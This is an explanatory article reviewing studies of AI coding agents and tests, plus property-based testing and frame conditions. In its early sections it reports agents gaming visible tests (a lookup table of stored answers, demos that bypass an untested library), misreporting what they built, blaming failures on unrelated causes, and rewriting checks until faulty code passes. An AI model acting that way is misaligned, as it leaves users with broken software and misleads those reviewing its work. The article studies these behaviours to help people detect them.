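| GPT-5.5 | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests with a warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

With the tests available, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222 out of 222. The other, a GPT-5.5 run, never used the tests, finished in about nine minutes and scored 161. But seven of the 12 runs failed at least part of the audit. Someone who installed one of those libraries might get selection code that the tests had never exercised, or no selection code at all.

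To confirm the audit, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing and reran the tests, a procedure known as ablation. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change broke 12 of the 29. None of the 12 unused parts caused a test failure when disabled, but all three of the working parts they tried did. Anyone who receives code from an agent can run the same check by disabling the code that is supposed to do the work and seeing whether any test fails.

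Across its six runs with tests available, Claude failed the audit on 4 of 24 parts, all in runs without the warning. GPT-5.5 failed on 16 of 24, with failures in every run in which it used the tests, with or without the warning. In one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In another, it delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, but still listed sorting, selection and resizing in its closing message among the things it had built.

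Even the intact libraries were missing things. In all three runs without tests, Claude produced a package manifest (the file needed to publish the library), 10 or 11 files of its own tests, and strict type checking. In its six runs with tests, it produced no manifest or tests of its own, and turned on strict type checking only once. GPT-5.5 also wrote no tests when it had access to the 222 provided tests. An agent that already has a good test suite has less need to write another, and the missing manifests partly reflect a different choice of build tools. But later maintainers would have neither the hidden suite nor any other tests.

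These results probably arose because each failing test led to an edit, and the shortest way to make that test pass was to edit the demo, where the change would affect the test's result. Claude would then have chosen the least work for each edit without considering the total. Plain laziness doesn't explain the results, because Claude worked for 65 to 221 minutes in the runs with tests and 17 to 27 minutes in the runs without them. Writing a library that nobody uses also takes more work than writing one that the demo calls, because the agent has to write the same logic twice.

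The study covers one task, with three runs per condition, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is elsewhere. The clean audits in the runs without tests are also weaker evidence than they seem. In those runs the researchers wrote the demos for scoring, so the agents delivered no demo into which they could have copied the library's behaviour. The results don't favour withholding tests either, since the agents without them missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours, mostly because their own tests didn't involve using the table in a browser as a user would.

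### When a gap between test suites means gaming

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied a wider range of work in May 2026. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser whose reference version has about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a visible test suite, and the researchers score the result on held-out tests as well. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may do all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a program that meets it passes both suites. They measure the difference as

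Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests passed and s_test is the share of held-out tests passed. One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models. Nearly all of them passed almost every visible test, so they differed mainly in their held-out scores. Models that do better on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, but even the strongest model had a gap.

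Gaps also tended to be larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it can't be used to predict the gap in a particular project. Still, no task under 10,000 lines had a gap above 21 points, while the largest gap among tasks over 25,000 lines was 100 points.

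Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably help, and in several settings the gap grew. In an earlier experiment with graphics-processor code, the same team compared speed-ups measured on an isolated piece of code with the speed of a full training run. The gap between the two success rates rose from 26.4% after ten optimisation steps to 57.8% after a hundred.

The C compiler task shows how a search can cause this. A search program called AIDE ran a Codex agent repeatedly and selected candidates by their visible test score. One attempt produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another produced a 2,900-line lookup table, a larger version of the one in the first section, which recognised the visible test programs and printed their stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests, so AIDE chose it over the compiler,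 although it passed none of the held-out tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent games the tests at the expense of what the user wanted. But an honest programmer of limited skill would also do worse on the held-out tests, because combining features is harder than implementing them one by one and leads to more bugs.

Several of their own results favour this simpler explanation. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more failures came from missed edge cases or from features that worked alone but not together. They say the database with the 65-point gap was not a deliberate hack. They also tried adding combined tests to the visible suite, which should close the gap if agents neglect combinations only because no visible test covers them. For one database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. But on the C compiler it grew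 by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved, which suggests that the agents found the combinations hard.

A better test of the label would have the same model build the same program with and without the visible tests. If access to the tests lowered the held-out score, the tests would have drawn the agent's work away from the rest of the specification. *Building to the Test* made this kind of comparison, whereas SpecBench's agents always had visible tests. The user gets a broken program either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A stronger model may fix bugs caused by lack of skill, while bugs caused by neglect require a check on whatever the agent neglected.

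One of their cases fits neither explanation well. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a suite of more than 900 valid C programs as its tests, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost the whole gap came from invalid programs it should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Detecting such an error is far easier than generating correct machine code, and there was no sign of gaming. But the tie-breaking argument applies to the rule against accepting invalid programs, because the development suite contained only valid ones and breaking the rule had no effect on the score.

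### Tests that agents write for themselves

Users often supply no tests, and the agent works towards tests it writes itself. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how much those tests reveal. In October 2026 they gave 10 agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 tasks from the histories of real projects. In each task, the agent builds a feature and then extends it in one or more stages. Held-out tests score every stage, but the agent never learns the results.

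The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. In those stages, the held-out tests of the new behaviour passed 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% across all stages, so a pass on the agent's own tests raised the chance that the work was right by only about two percentage points. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the study, the held-out tests passed in 68.6% of stages where its own last tests had passed and in 68.1% of those where they had failed. Because some stages are harder than others, the researchers also compared agents on the same stage. In that comparison, the held-out tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's own last tests had passed and 47.9% of the time when they had not.

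In 68.4% of stages, the agents' tests exercised every acceptance criterion in the specification, yet the code still failed the held-out tests in 45% of those stages. An agent that misreads a requirement can write the same mistake into both the code and the test, so the test passes. In 34 of 60 closely examined failures where the agent's tests had covered every criterion and passed, the first expectation the code failed to meet was stated outright in a specification the agent had received. In another 14, it followed only from the existing code.

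Agents also tended to explain away failures. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to a pre-existing problem. It had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. Wang and colleagues also found that errors accumulated. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages but only 28.5% of complete features, and after a failed stage they continued without noticing the earlier error about 95% of the time.

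Few of these failures look like attempts to save effort. They matter here because an agent that stops when its own tests pass has decided for itself what counts as finished. If it misunderstood or forgot a requirement, its tests don't check for it, so code that violates the requirement can pass them as well as code that meets it.

### Habits that no test rewards

GenProg had nothing to go on except the tests and the faulty program. Language models have trained on enormous amounts of code written by people, and they tend to write programs that resemble it, including parts that no test scores. One way to show this is to add a term to the earlier formula:

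S(p) + H(p) − λC(p)

H(p) stands for how strongly the model's habits and its instructions favour program p. The model now chooses the careful version of `transfer` if that version's advantage in H is larger than the added penalty for the lock and the permission check. Training on test scores alone does nothing to preserve that advantage, and the eight attempts above show how such training could gradually reduce it.

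Agents in the studies showed signs of such habits. In *Building to the Test*, five of the six agents that worked without tests included a package manifest and all six wrote their own tests, although no hidden test checked for either. The instructions had asked for a production-grade library, which probably helped. GPT-5.5 kept strict type checking in all nine of its runs because the project generator it used turns this on by default, so good habits can come from tools as well as from models. Four of Claude's six runs with tests got a perfect score and produced a library that the demo actually used. Keyboard navigation stayed in the library in 10 of the 11 runs that had both tests and a demo, even when other parts did not. In *FEATUREARC*, only 3.3% of the runs that got the complete new feature working broke existing behaviour covered by the held-out regression tests.

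These habits vary between models. The two agents in *Building to the Test* behaved very differently under identical instructions, so a user who has seen one model add locks without being asked can't assume that the next model will. A later section covers how far these habits extend and why maintainers still reject many patches that pass.

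## Writing universal requirements as property-based tests

A property-based test consists of a general rule and a description of the inputs it applies to. A tool generates inputs that fit the description, runs the code on each, and reports any input for which the rule fails. For example, the rule that no transfer creates or destroys money can be written as one line of code that checks that the balances add up to the same total before and after a transfer.

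*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the method as a Haskell library of about 300 lines. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) cites a count of more than 50 reimplementations in 36 languages by 2019. Agents in most of the studies below used Hypothesis, the Python version.

### From a rule to a small failing case

The first section mentioned a version of `transfer` that reads both balances before it writes either of them back:

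```python
def transfer(ledger, source, target, amount):
    source_balance = ledger[source]
    target_balance = ledger[target]
    ledger[source] = source_balance - amount
    ledger[target] = target_balance + amount
    return ledger[source], ledger[target]
```

The transfer code creates money when an account pays itself, because the second write overwrites the deduction. The three original tests miss this, since they all use two different accounts.

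This property-based test checks the total on a ledger of five accounts:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

accounts = st.integers(0, 4)
balances = st.lists(st.integers(100, 1000), min_size=5, max_size=5)
amounts = st.integers(1, 100)

@given(balances, accounts, accounts, amounts)
def test_total_stays_the_same(start, source, target, amount):
    ledger = dict(enumerate(start))
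    transfer(ledger, source, target, amount)
    assert sum(ledger.values()) == sum(start)
```

The last line is the rule. The three definitions near the top are generators, which describe the inputs to draw. Every account starts with at least 100 and no transfer exceeds 100, so the source account always has enough money. Hypothesis runs the test on 100 random inputs by default.

The first failing case may be cluttered, for example with balances of 512, 733, 190, 868 and 401 and a transfer of 67 from account 3 to account 3. The tool then shrinks it by trying simpler inputs and keeping any that still fail. Here it should end with five balances of 100 and a transfer of 1 from account 0 to account 0, which raises the total from 500 to 501. Someone who reads that case will soon notice that the two accounts are the same. Claessen and Hughes credit shrinking to Andy Gill, an early user who added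 it to the original QuickCheck design because some of his failing cases were too large to understand.

### How many cases are enough

Let p be the chance that one generated case exposes a bug. If the cases are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The self-transfer bug shows whenever the generator picks the same account twice. If it picks uniformly from N accounts, p = 1/N.

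| Accounts in the generator | p | Chance that 100 cases find the bug | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | Almost certain (about one run in 5 billion misses it) | 14 |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

A run of 100 cases on a ledger with 1,000 accounts misses the bug nine times out of ten, even though the larger ledger looks more realistic. Hughes calls such coincidences collisions and advises testers to choose generators with them in mind. If a tool drew two numbers uniformly from all 64-bit integers, they would practically never be equal. With QuickCheck's standard generator, two integers are equal in about 3.3% of cases, and Hughes raised that to 9.3% by drawing from a smaller range. Since real tools don't draw uniformly, the formula is only a rough guide to what they will find.

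A generator can also waste cases on inputs that test very little. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an item into a sorted list by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. Short lists are more often sorted by chance, so in one run of 100 passing cases, only 19 used a list with more than one element. They recommend generating sorted lists directly. QuickCheck can also count how often each kind of case occurred, and they warn that without such a count, many passing tests can give "a false sense of security".

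After 100 cases without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3%, because a bug with a larger p would have caused a failure in at least 95% of such runs. For n cases, the limit is roughly 3/n. This limit applies only to inputs drawn by the generator. The self-transfer bug on 1,000 accounts has a p of 0.1%, well below the limit, but a thief who knows about it can trigger it every time. No number of cases can confirm the rule, since it is a prohibition, but running more cases makes finding a bug more likely. Thirty nightly runs of 100 new cases each would find the self-transfer bug with a probability of 95%.

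### Where rules come from

According to Hughes, developers who are new to the method often struggle to think of a rule. The obvious one, that the output equals the right answer, needs a second program to compute the right answer. If the tester writes that program by copying the first, it will contain the same mistakes. Most useful rules come from one of these sources:

- An invariant stays true after every operation. The total of all balances is an invariant of the ledger.
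- A round trip undoes an operation and should end where it started. If 30 moves from one account to another and back again, the ledger should be as it was.
- A model is a simpler program that gives the same answers, perhaps slowly. A model of the ledger could keep a list of all transfers and work out each balance from the opening balance, plus everything received, minus everything sent.
- A relation between two runs compares two results without knowing what either should be. Moving 10 and then 20 should leave the same ledger as moving 30 at once.

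Rules that look equally sensible can catch different bugs. The round trip exposes the self-transfer bug, because an account that sends itself 30 twice gains 60. Comparing two transfers with a single one misses the bug, because the faulty function adds 10 and then 20 in one run and 30 in the other, so both ledgers are wrong by the same amount.

### Programs that satisfy a rule without doing the job

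Many single rules accept useless programs. A `transfer` function that does nothing satisfies the bans on overdrafts and lost money, and a sorting function that drops half its input still returns a sorted list. Hughes gives the example of a function that should reverse a list but returns it unchanged. It passes the rule that reversing twice restores the original, but one ordinary test that expects [3, 2, 1] from [1, 2, 3] would catch the error. This is a good reason to keep existing input-output tests when adding rules.

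To find out what a set of rules misses, a tester can break the program on purpose and run the tests on the broken version. If it passes, the tester adds a rule that rejects it. Suppose that the ledger's owner has four rules:

- Total: the sum of all balances stays the same.
- Movement: between two different accounts, the source loses the amount and the target gains it.
- Return value: the function returns the two balances now in the ledger.
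- Overdraft: an amount larger than the source balance leaves the ledger unchanged. This rule needs its own generator, because the one above never produces such an amount.

Each row of the table breaks an otherwise correct `transfer` in one way.

| Broken version | Total | Movement | Return value | Overdraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Reads both balances before writing | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
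| Returns the balances from before the transfer | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Doesn't check for sufficient funds | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Also moves 1 from a third account to a fourth | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

All four rules are needed, since each catches a version that passes the other three. The last version passes all four, and catching it requires a rule about untouched state, which the next section covers.

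Hughes did the same with eight broken versions of a search tree, a data structure that keeps its entries in order. Rules that checked only whether the tree was still in order missed five of the bugs. Rules about the result of a single call together caught all eight, as did relations between calls and comparisons with a model. Comparisons with a model exposed bugs fastest, needing 5.8 random cases on average, against 56 for relations between calls and 77 for rules about a single call. One bug was in the function that the generator used to build trees, so rules about other, correct functions failed too. Hughes therefore tests the generator before trusting any other failure.

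### How well agents write property-based tests

Finding rules takes time and knowledge of the code, and agents can now do much of this work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues gave the job to Claude Opus 4.1, which is now several generations old. The agent read the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages, wrote rules, ran them, and decided which failures to report as bugs. It produced 984 reports across 933 modules. Two of the researchers examined 50 reports, drawn at random from the 80% that the model had scored highest, and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% worth reporting to the maintainers. A valid bug cost about $10 to find. One bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a random number function that should never return a negative number sometimes did, and the maintainers merged a fix.

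Some false alarms came from rules that sounded right but that the developers never intended. For example, the agent checked that a function that calculates the date of Easter returns a Sunday. For the Julian calendar it sometimes doesn't, and the maintainers said this was deliberate, though confusing.

That study can't show how many bugs the agent missed, because nobody knows how many the packages contain. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries for *PBT-Bench* and divided them into 100 problems. They chose bugs that the libraries' own tests miss and that simple random inputs rarely trigger. An agent reads the documentation and writes tests. It gets credit for a bug if one of its tests fails on the faulty library and passes once the researchers repair that bug alone.

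When instructed to write property-based tests, the models found between 42.1% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but only 39.3% when told just to write a failing test. In that case it exposed at least one bug in 97% of the problems but usually stopped there, and it found every bug in only 12% of them. Telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole specification closed almost all of the gap without any advice on which kinds of rule to look for, though such advice did help weaker models.

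In a sample of bugs that agents missed when writing property-based tests, the generator was often at fault. In 31% of these failures, its range excluded the values that trigger the bug. In another 31%, the agent misused `assume()`, a function that discards inputs that don't meet a condition, and filtered out the inputs that would have exposed the bug. For the ledger, an agent might write `assume(source != target)` because a transfer to oneself seems pointless. The test would then pass on the faulty function however many cases it ran.

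Some of these scores may be too high, because Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Spec-Driven PBT* that the benchmark's documentation sometimes gives away the rules or even the bugs. After they rewrote the documentation, Claude Opus 5 found 85% or 88% of the planted bugs, depending on the method.

Python libraries are also fairly easy to test, because a test can call them directly. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) extended the work to ten programs, including databases, compilers and system software. It used the agent from the 2025 study, now running on Claude Opus 5. In one case, the agent tested cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule, by writing a 92-line model of the rules in the manual. The model showed that a job scheduled for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, was also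 listed for midnight on Monday.

The team reported 180 bugs. By the time of the study, maintainers had confirmed 109 of them, including 65 that nobody else had reported, and had rejected three. They had not yet answered most of the rest. Of the 180 bugs, 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The others were wrong results, which a tool that looks only for crashes would miss.

The rejection rate is low largely because Naziri and colleagues filtered the failures before reporting any. Another agent discarded likely false alarms, and a person read and reproduced each remaining case. In a separate part of the study, they examined 30 of the distinct failures that the agent's tests had produced, and only nine were real bugs. Without filtering, most failures are therefore likely to be mistakes in the tests, although with a sample of 30, the true share of real bugs could be anywhere from 17% to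 48%.

### Rules that repeat the code's mistakes

An agent that writes rules after reading the code may copy a bug into the rule. Suppose it reads the faulty `transfer` above and writes the rule that after every transfer, the target holds `amount` more than before. The function's second assignment guarantees this for every input, including a transfer from an account to itself, so the faulty function passes the test. A correct function would fail it, because it leaves the balance unchanged when an account pays itself.

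In November 2026, Shukla and colleagues compared rules derived from written product requirements with rules derived from code, using 25 applications that Claude models had built from such requirements. One agent read the requirements and wrote its rules before opening the code. It could then revise the rules and use the code to look for inputs likely to violate them. The other agent saw only the code. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 5. A third agent judged whether each test failure revealed a bug, without knowing which method had produced the test.

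The two agents found 169 bugs in total. Both found 70 of these, the agent with the requirements found another 56, and the agent with only the code found another 43. The difference between their totals, 126 and 113, is small enough to be chance. The researchers checked 25 of the bugs by hand and considered all of them genuine, though they were unsure whether four mattered in practice.

The bugs that only one agent found differed in kind. A photo-sharing application's requirements stated that following a public account takes effect immediately. The first agent tested this with six different histories between two users. The test failed when the follower had sent a request while the account was still private, because the request stayed pending after the account became public. The second agent was better at finding badly handled inputs. In a shopping application, for example, it found that an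 empty quantity field added one item to the cart.

In one chat application, the requirements allow a member with permission to remove others to remove someone of equal rank. The code implemented this rule twice, correctly where it carried out the removal and incorrectly where it decided whether to show the button. Two agents, one with the requirements and one with only the code, noticed the disagreement, but the one with only the code proposed changing the correct part to match the wrong one. If both parts had contained the same mistake, a test that only compared them would have passed.

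Reading the code is still valuable. In a stricter comparison, one agent had to write all its rules from the requirements before opening the code, while the other took its rules from the code alone. The rules from the requirements exposed 78 bugs and those from the code exposed 117, with only 37 in common. The requirements did not cover many of the things that went wrong.

### Checks that reject correct programs

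A check can accept a faulty program or reject a correct one, and most evaluations measure only the first error. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) measures both, using 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. In each task, the agent receives one requirement in plain language and code that implements the feature, but is not told whether the code is correct. It writes checks that should work for any input and a separate program that supplies the inputs, much like the rule and the generator of a property-based test.

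The researchers then ran the checks on several versions of the code. One was the original, which meets the requirement. Another violated it in a way the project's own tests didn't catch. The rest differed from the original only in ways the requirement allows. An agent succeeded at a task if its checks rejected the faulty version and accepted all the others.

The last column comes from a subset of 100 tasks, which the agents did once when shown correct code and once when shown the faulty version.

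| Agent | Caught the violation | Rejected a correct version | Succeeded | Succeeded when shown correct code, then faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | 65%, then 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | 52%, then 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | 52%, then 28% |
| GLM-5.3 in OpenCode | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | 68%, then 39% |

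GPT-5.6 Sol caught more violations than GLM-5.3 but also rejected more correct programs, so the two performed about equally overall. Poor choice of inputs explained at most 42% of any agent's failures. The larger problem was the checks themselves, in which agents often required a detail that came from the code they had seen and was not in the requirement.

The agents had instructions to follow the requirement and not the code, but all four did much worse when the code was faulty. When their own checks rejected it, none of them could reliably tell whether the check or the code was at fault. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded that the check was wrong and changed it until the faulty code passed. Claude's rate of catching violations on the subset fell from 66% to 33%. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always blamed the code. They still caught violations at almost the same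 rate, but their checks now rejected the original, correct version in 29% and 41% of tasks, respectively.

### Practical choices

These results suggest that the person who wants the software should decide the rules, even if only in words. "No transfer changes the total" takes seconds to write and requires no knowledge of the code. An agent can turn that rule into a test, and can also propose further rules from the written requirements before it reads the code. The agent in *Spec-Driven PBT* kept its rules in a plain-language file, which someone can review without reading the tests or the program. A second agent can then read the code and look for badly handled inputs. Both agents should be told to cover the whole specification, since a request for a failing test may produce just one.

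Reviewers of the rules should also look at the generators, because a sensible rule with a bad generator can still pass when the code is faulty. It's worth checking for small ranges that produce collisions and every use of `assume()`. Running the tests against a few deliberately broken versions, such as a `transfer` that does nothing, will show whether they can fail at all.

The agent that writes the program can usually see the rules. It can learn from them what the owner wants, and a lookup table of stored answers won't help it when the inputs change on every run. None of the studies above measured whether agents write better programs when they see such tests. As a precaution, the owner can stop the agent from editing the rules and generators, because a single added `assume(source != target)` would make the failing test pass. The owner can also hold out one test, perhaps a comparison with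 a model that uses a different generator. The held-out test should check only requirements that the agent has received in words, or the agent may fail it for breaking a rule it had no way of knowing.

When a rule fails, the shrunk case shows an input on which the rule and the code disagree, and someone has to check the requirement to decide which is wrong. If the code is wrong, the shrunk case makes a good ordinary test to keep after the repair. Often the rule is wrong instead. When Claessen and Hughes tested their own program for matching logical formulas, they found no bugs in the program but several errors in their rules, and getting the rules right took perhaps more work than writing the program.

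If a rule fails on correct code, the easiest repair is to exclude the inputs on which it fails. This is right when the program was never meant to handle those inputs, but otherwise it may hide a bug. Hughes had a rule that the order of two insertions into a search tree doesn't matter, which is false when both use the same key. A version that excluded equal keys caught one of the three insertion bugs, while a version that stated the right result for equal keys caught all three. Similarly, the rule that the target always gains `amount` should be changed to require a gain of `amount` when the accounts differ and no change when they are the same.

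## Limiting what a change may alter

In the previous section, one broken version of `transfer` passed all four of the owner's rules even though it also moved 1 from a third account to a fourth. The rules covered the accounts in the transfer and the total, but none protected the other accounts. In computer science, a frame condition is a statement of what an operation must leave unchanged, and a patch can have one too.

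The ledger's owner wants to limit changes in three ways. A transfer should not change accounts that aren't part of it. An agent that repairs `transfer` should not rewrite code that the repair doesn't need. While it works, the agent also should not disturb files, databases or online services that it can reach but that are unrelated to the task.

### Why "nothing else changes" is hard to specify

Programmers often specify an operation by a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. For a transfer between two different accounts, the postcondition might be

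balance′(source) = balance(source) − amount

balance′(target) = balance(target) + amount

where balance′ means the balance after the transfer. A person who reads this assumes that nothing else changes. But a postcondition allows every outcome that it doesn't rule out, so a version that also empties a third account satisfies it. In a ledger of 1,000 accounts, the postcondition leaves out 998 facts, one for each account whose balance must stay the same. A single rule can replace them all:

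∀a: (a ≠ source ∧ a ≠ target) ⇒ balance′(a) = balance(a)

This rule covers only balances, though. If accounts also have owners and overdraft limits, a transfer must leave those unchanged too, and each needs its own rule. Every other operation, such as a deposit, needs its own set of rules. A system with 10 operations and 20 kinds of state could need up to 200 rules, most of them for state that the operation doesn't change.

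Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993), in *″And nothing else″*, gave examples of specifications that had become long, awkward and difficult to change because specifiers had no way to express that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)". They found the problem particularly acute in object-oriented programs with inheritance, where programmers extend existing classes. AI researchers had met the same difficulty about twenty years earlier, when they tried to describe actions in logic, and had named it the frame problem.

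Borgida and colleagues borrowed a remedy from that field, called explanation closure axioms. Instead of listing everything that each operation preserves, the specifier lists, for each kind of state, everything that can change it. For a ledger that offers only transfers and deposits, one such axiom would be:

*If the balance of account a changed, then the operation was a transfer with a as its source or target, or a deposit into a.*

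A transfer from account 3 to account 8 can't explain a change in account 5, so account 5's balance must stay the same. The system with 20 kinds of state needs 20 axioms instead of 200 rules. Writing the axioms also reminds specifiers of things they may have forgotten, such as a monthly fee. The axioms use ordinary predicate logic, so they need no special proof tools. The researchers also outlined an algorithm that generates the axioms for specifications in a restricted language.

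### Modifies clauses and the frame rule

Many verification languages offer a shorter notation, the modifies clause. For `transfer`, it might look like this:

`modifies balance[source], balance[target]`

The clause permits the function to change only those two balances. It doesn't require any change, so the specification still needs a postcondition. A verification tool can prove from the code that the clause holds for every input.

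Someone still has to write the clause, and it may need to mention state that a caller can't see, such as a private record of recent transfers. Meyer, in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, called framing one of the most vexing open problems in verification and proposed a method that infers frame conditions from postconditions, so programmers don't have to write them. A commenter objected that the real difficulty is state that the specification can't name, such as fields that another programmer later adds in a subclass.

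Separation logic, a logic for reasoning about programs that change memory, deals with untouched state in its proof rules. The formula P ∗ R means that P and R describe separate parts of memory. The notation {P} C {Q} means that code C, started where P holds, touches no existing memory outside the part P describes, and that Q holds if C finishes. The frame rule then allows the step

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

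provided that C doesn't assign to any variable that R mentions. For the ledger, P would describe the source and target accounts and R the other 998. A programmer proves that `transfer` works on two accounts, and the rule extends the proof to the whole ledger in one step. The ∗ also brings the self-transfer bug to light. "The source holds 100 ∗ the target holds 50" can't be true when both names refer to one account, so the proof covers only transfers between different accounts. A transfer from an account to itself needs a separate proof.

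### Comparing before and after

Without a verification tool, the owner can copy the ledger before a transfer and compare the copy with the result. This test uses the generators from the previous section:

```python
@given(balances, accounts, accounts, amounts)
def test_nothing_else_changes(start, source, target, amount):
    ledger = dict(enumerate(start))
    before = dict(ledger)
    transfer(ledger, source, target, amount)
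    changed = {a for a in before.keys() | ledger.keys()
               if before.get(a) != ledger.get(a)}
    assert changed <= {source, target}
```

The test collects every account that the function added, removed or left with a different balance, and checks that they all belong to the permitted set. It catches the version that moves 1 between two other accounts. The same test works for five accounts or 1,000.

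The copy has to be a separate dictionary. If a programmer writes `before = ledger`, both names refer to the same dictionary, so the test always passes. If accounts later become objects with a balance and an owner, `dict(ledger)` will copy only references to those objects, so the test will need Python's `copy.deepcopy` instead.

Even a proper snapshot misses several things:

- **State outside the snapshot.** The function might write to a log file, send an email or change a setting elsewhere in the program.
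- **Changes that the function reverses.** It could take 1 from a third account and put it back before returning. Another transfer that runs in between would see the wrong balance.
- **Reading.** A function that looks up a stranger's balance and passes it on leaves the ledger exactly as it was.
- **Inputs that the generator never draws.** Here, that includes every amount above 100.

A snapshot test may also fail correct code. If the bank introduces a transfer fee, for example, the test will fail until the account that collects the fee is added to the set of accounts allowed to change.

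### Code that a patch doesn't need

A patch's diff already provides the before-and-after comparison by listing the lines that the patch adds, removes or changes. But it doesn't show which of those changes the task required. Agents' patches are longer than those of human developers, and many people take this as evidence of over-editing, which means changing more than necessary.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, checked this in November by removing edits one at a time. They collected 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Of these runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and the rest on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks. They processed each run as follows:

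1. Split the final patch into units, which are blocks of neighbouring changed lines.
2. Trace each unit to the step in which the agent last wrote it.
3. Undo one unit, keep the rest of the patch, and rerun the task's tests.
4. Count the unit as needed if a test now fails and as unneeded if they all pass.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers who originally fixed the bugs. Most of the difference was in test files, and outside them the ratio was 1.09. Of the edits that the task didn't need or that the benchmark didn't grade, 61% were tests, 21% were code and 13% were documentation. On DeepSWE, where the agents built whole features, 58% of such edits were code.

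On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code units in the agents' patches were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' own patches. On DeepSWE, the average was about a fifth for both. Larger patches had a higher share of unneeded units, so about a quarter of all the agents' code units on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded.

"Unneeded" here means only that no test failed, so the rates are upper limits. By this standard, the lock and the permission check in the careful version of `transfer` would count as unneeded. In the Microsoft study of the data table, disabling code broke no tests, which revealed a library that the tests never exercised. When the tests still pass without a piece of code, either the code or the test suite has a problem, and someone has to find out which.

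Goel and colleagues therefore also used a stricter check, which compared the code's behaviour with that of the developer's fix. The agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers on this check, but it favours the developers' patches because it uses them as the standard. The data don't show whether agents or people over-edit more.

In 89% of the cases the researchers could probe, the unneeded code changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs the tests didn't cover. Reviewers can't skip such code, because it can change behaviour in ways nobody requested.

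### Where the extra code comes from

Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code units while writing the fix itself. Only 154 units came from steps in which the agent was exploring or reproducing the bug, although the researchers had predicted that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging, such as forgotten print statements. Stopping earlier would hardly have helped, since almost all of the unneeded code was already there when the agents' own tests first passed.

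As argued in an earlier section, agents working towards tests tend to leave out work that doesn't raise their score. An agent that over-edits does the opposite, putting effort into extra changes that don't raise its score. The most likely explanation is habit, the H(p) term in that section's formula. An agent that has learned to write checks for every odd input will write them whether or not the task requires them.

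Models differ a good deal in how much unneeded code they leave. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code units per task and Claude 0.34. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code.

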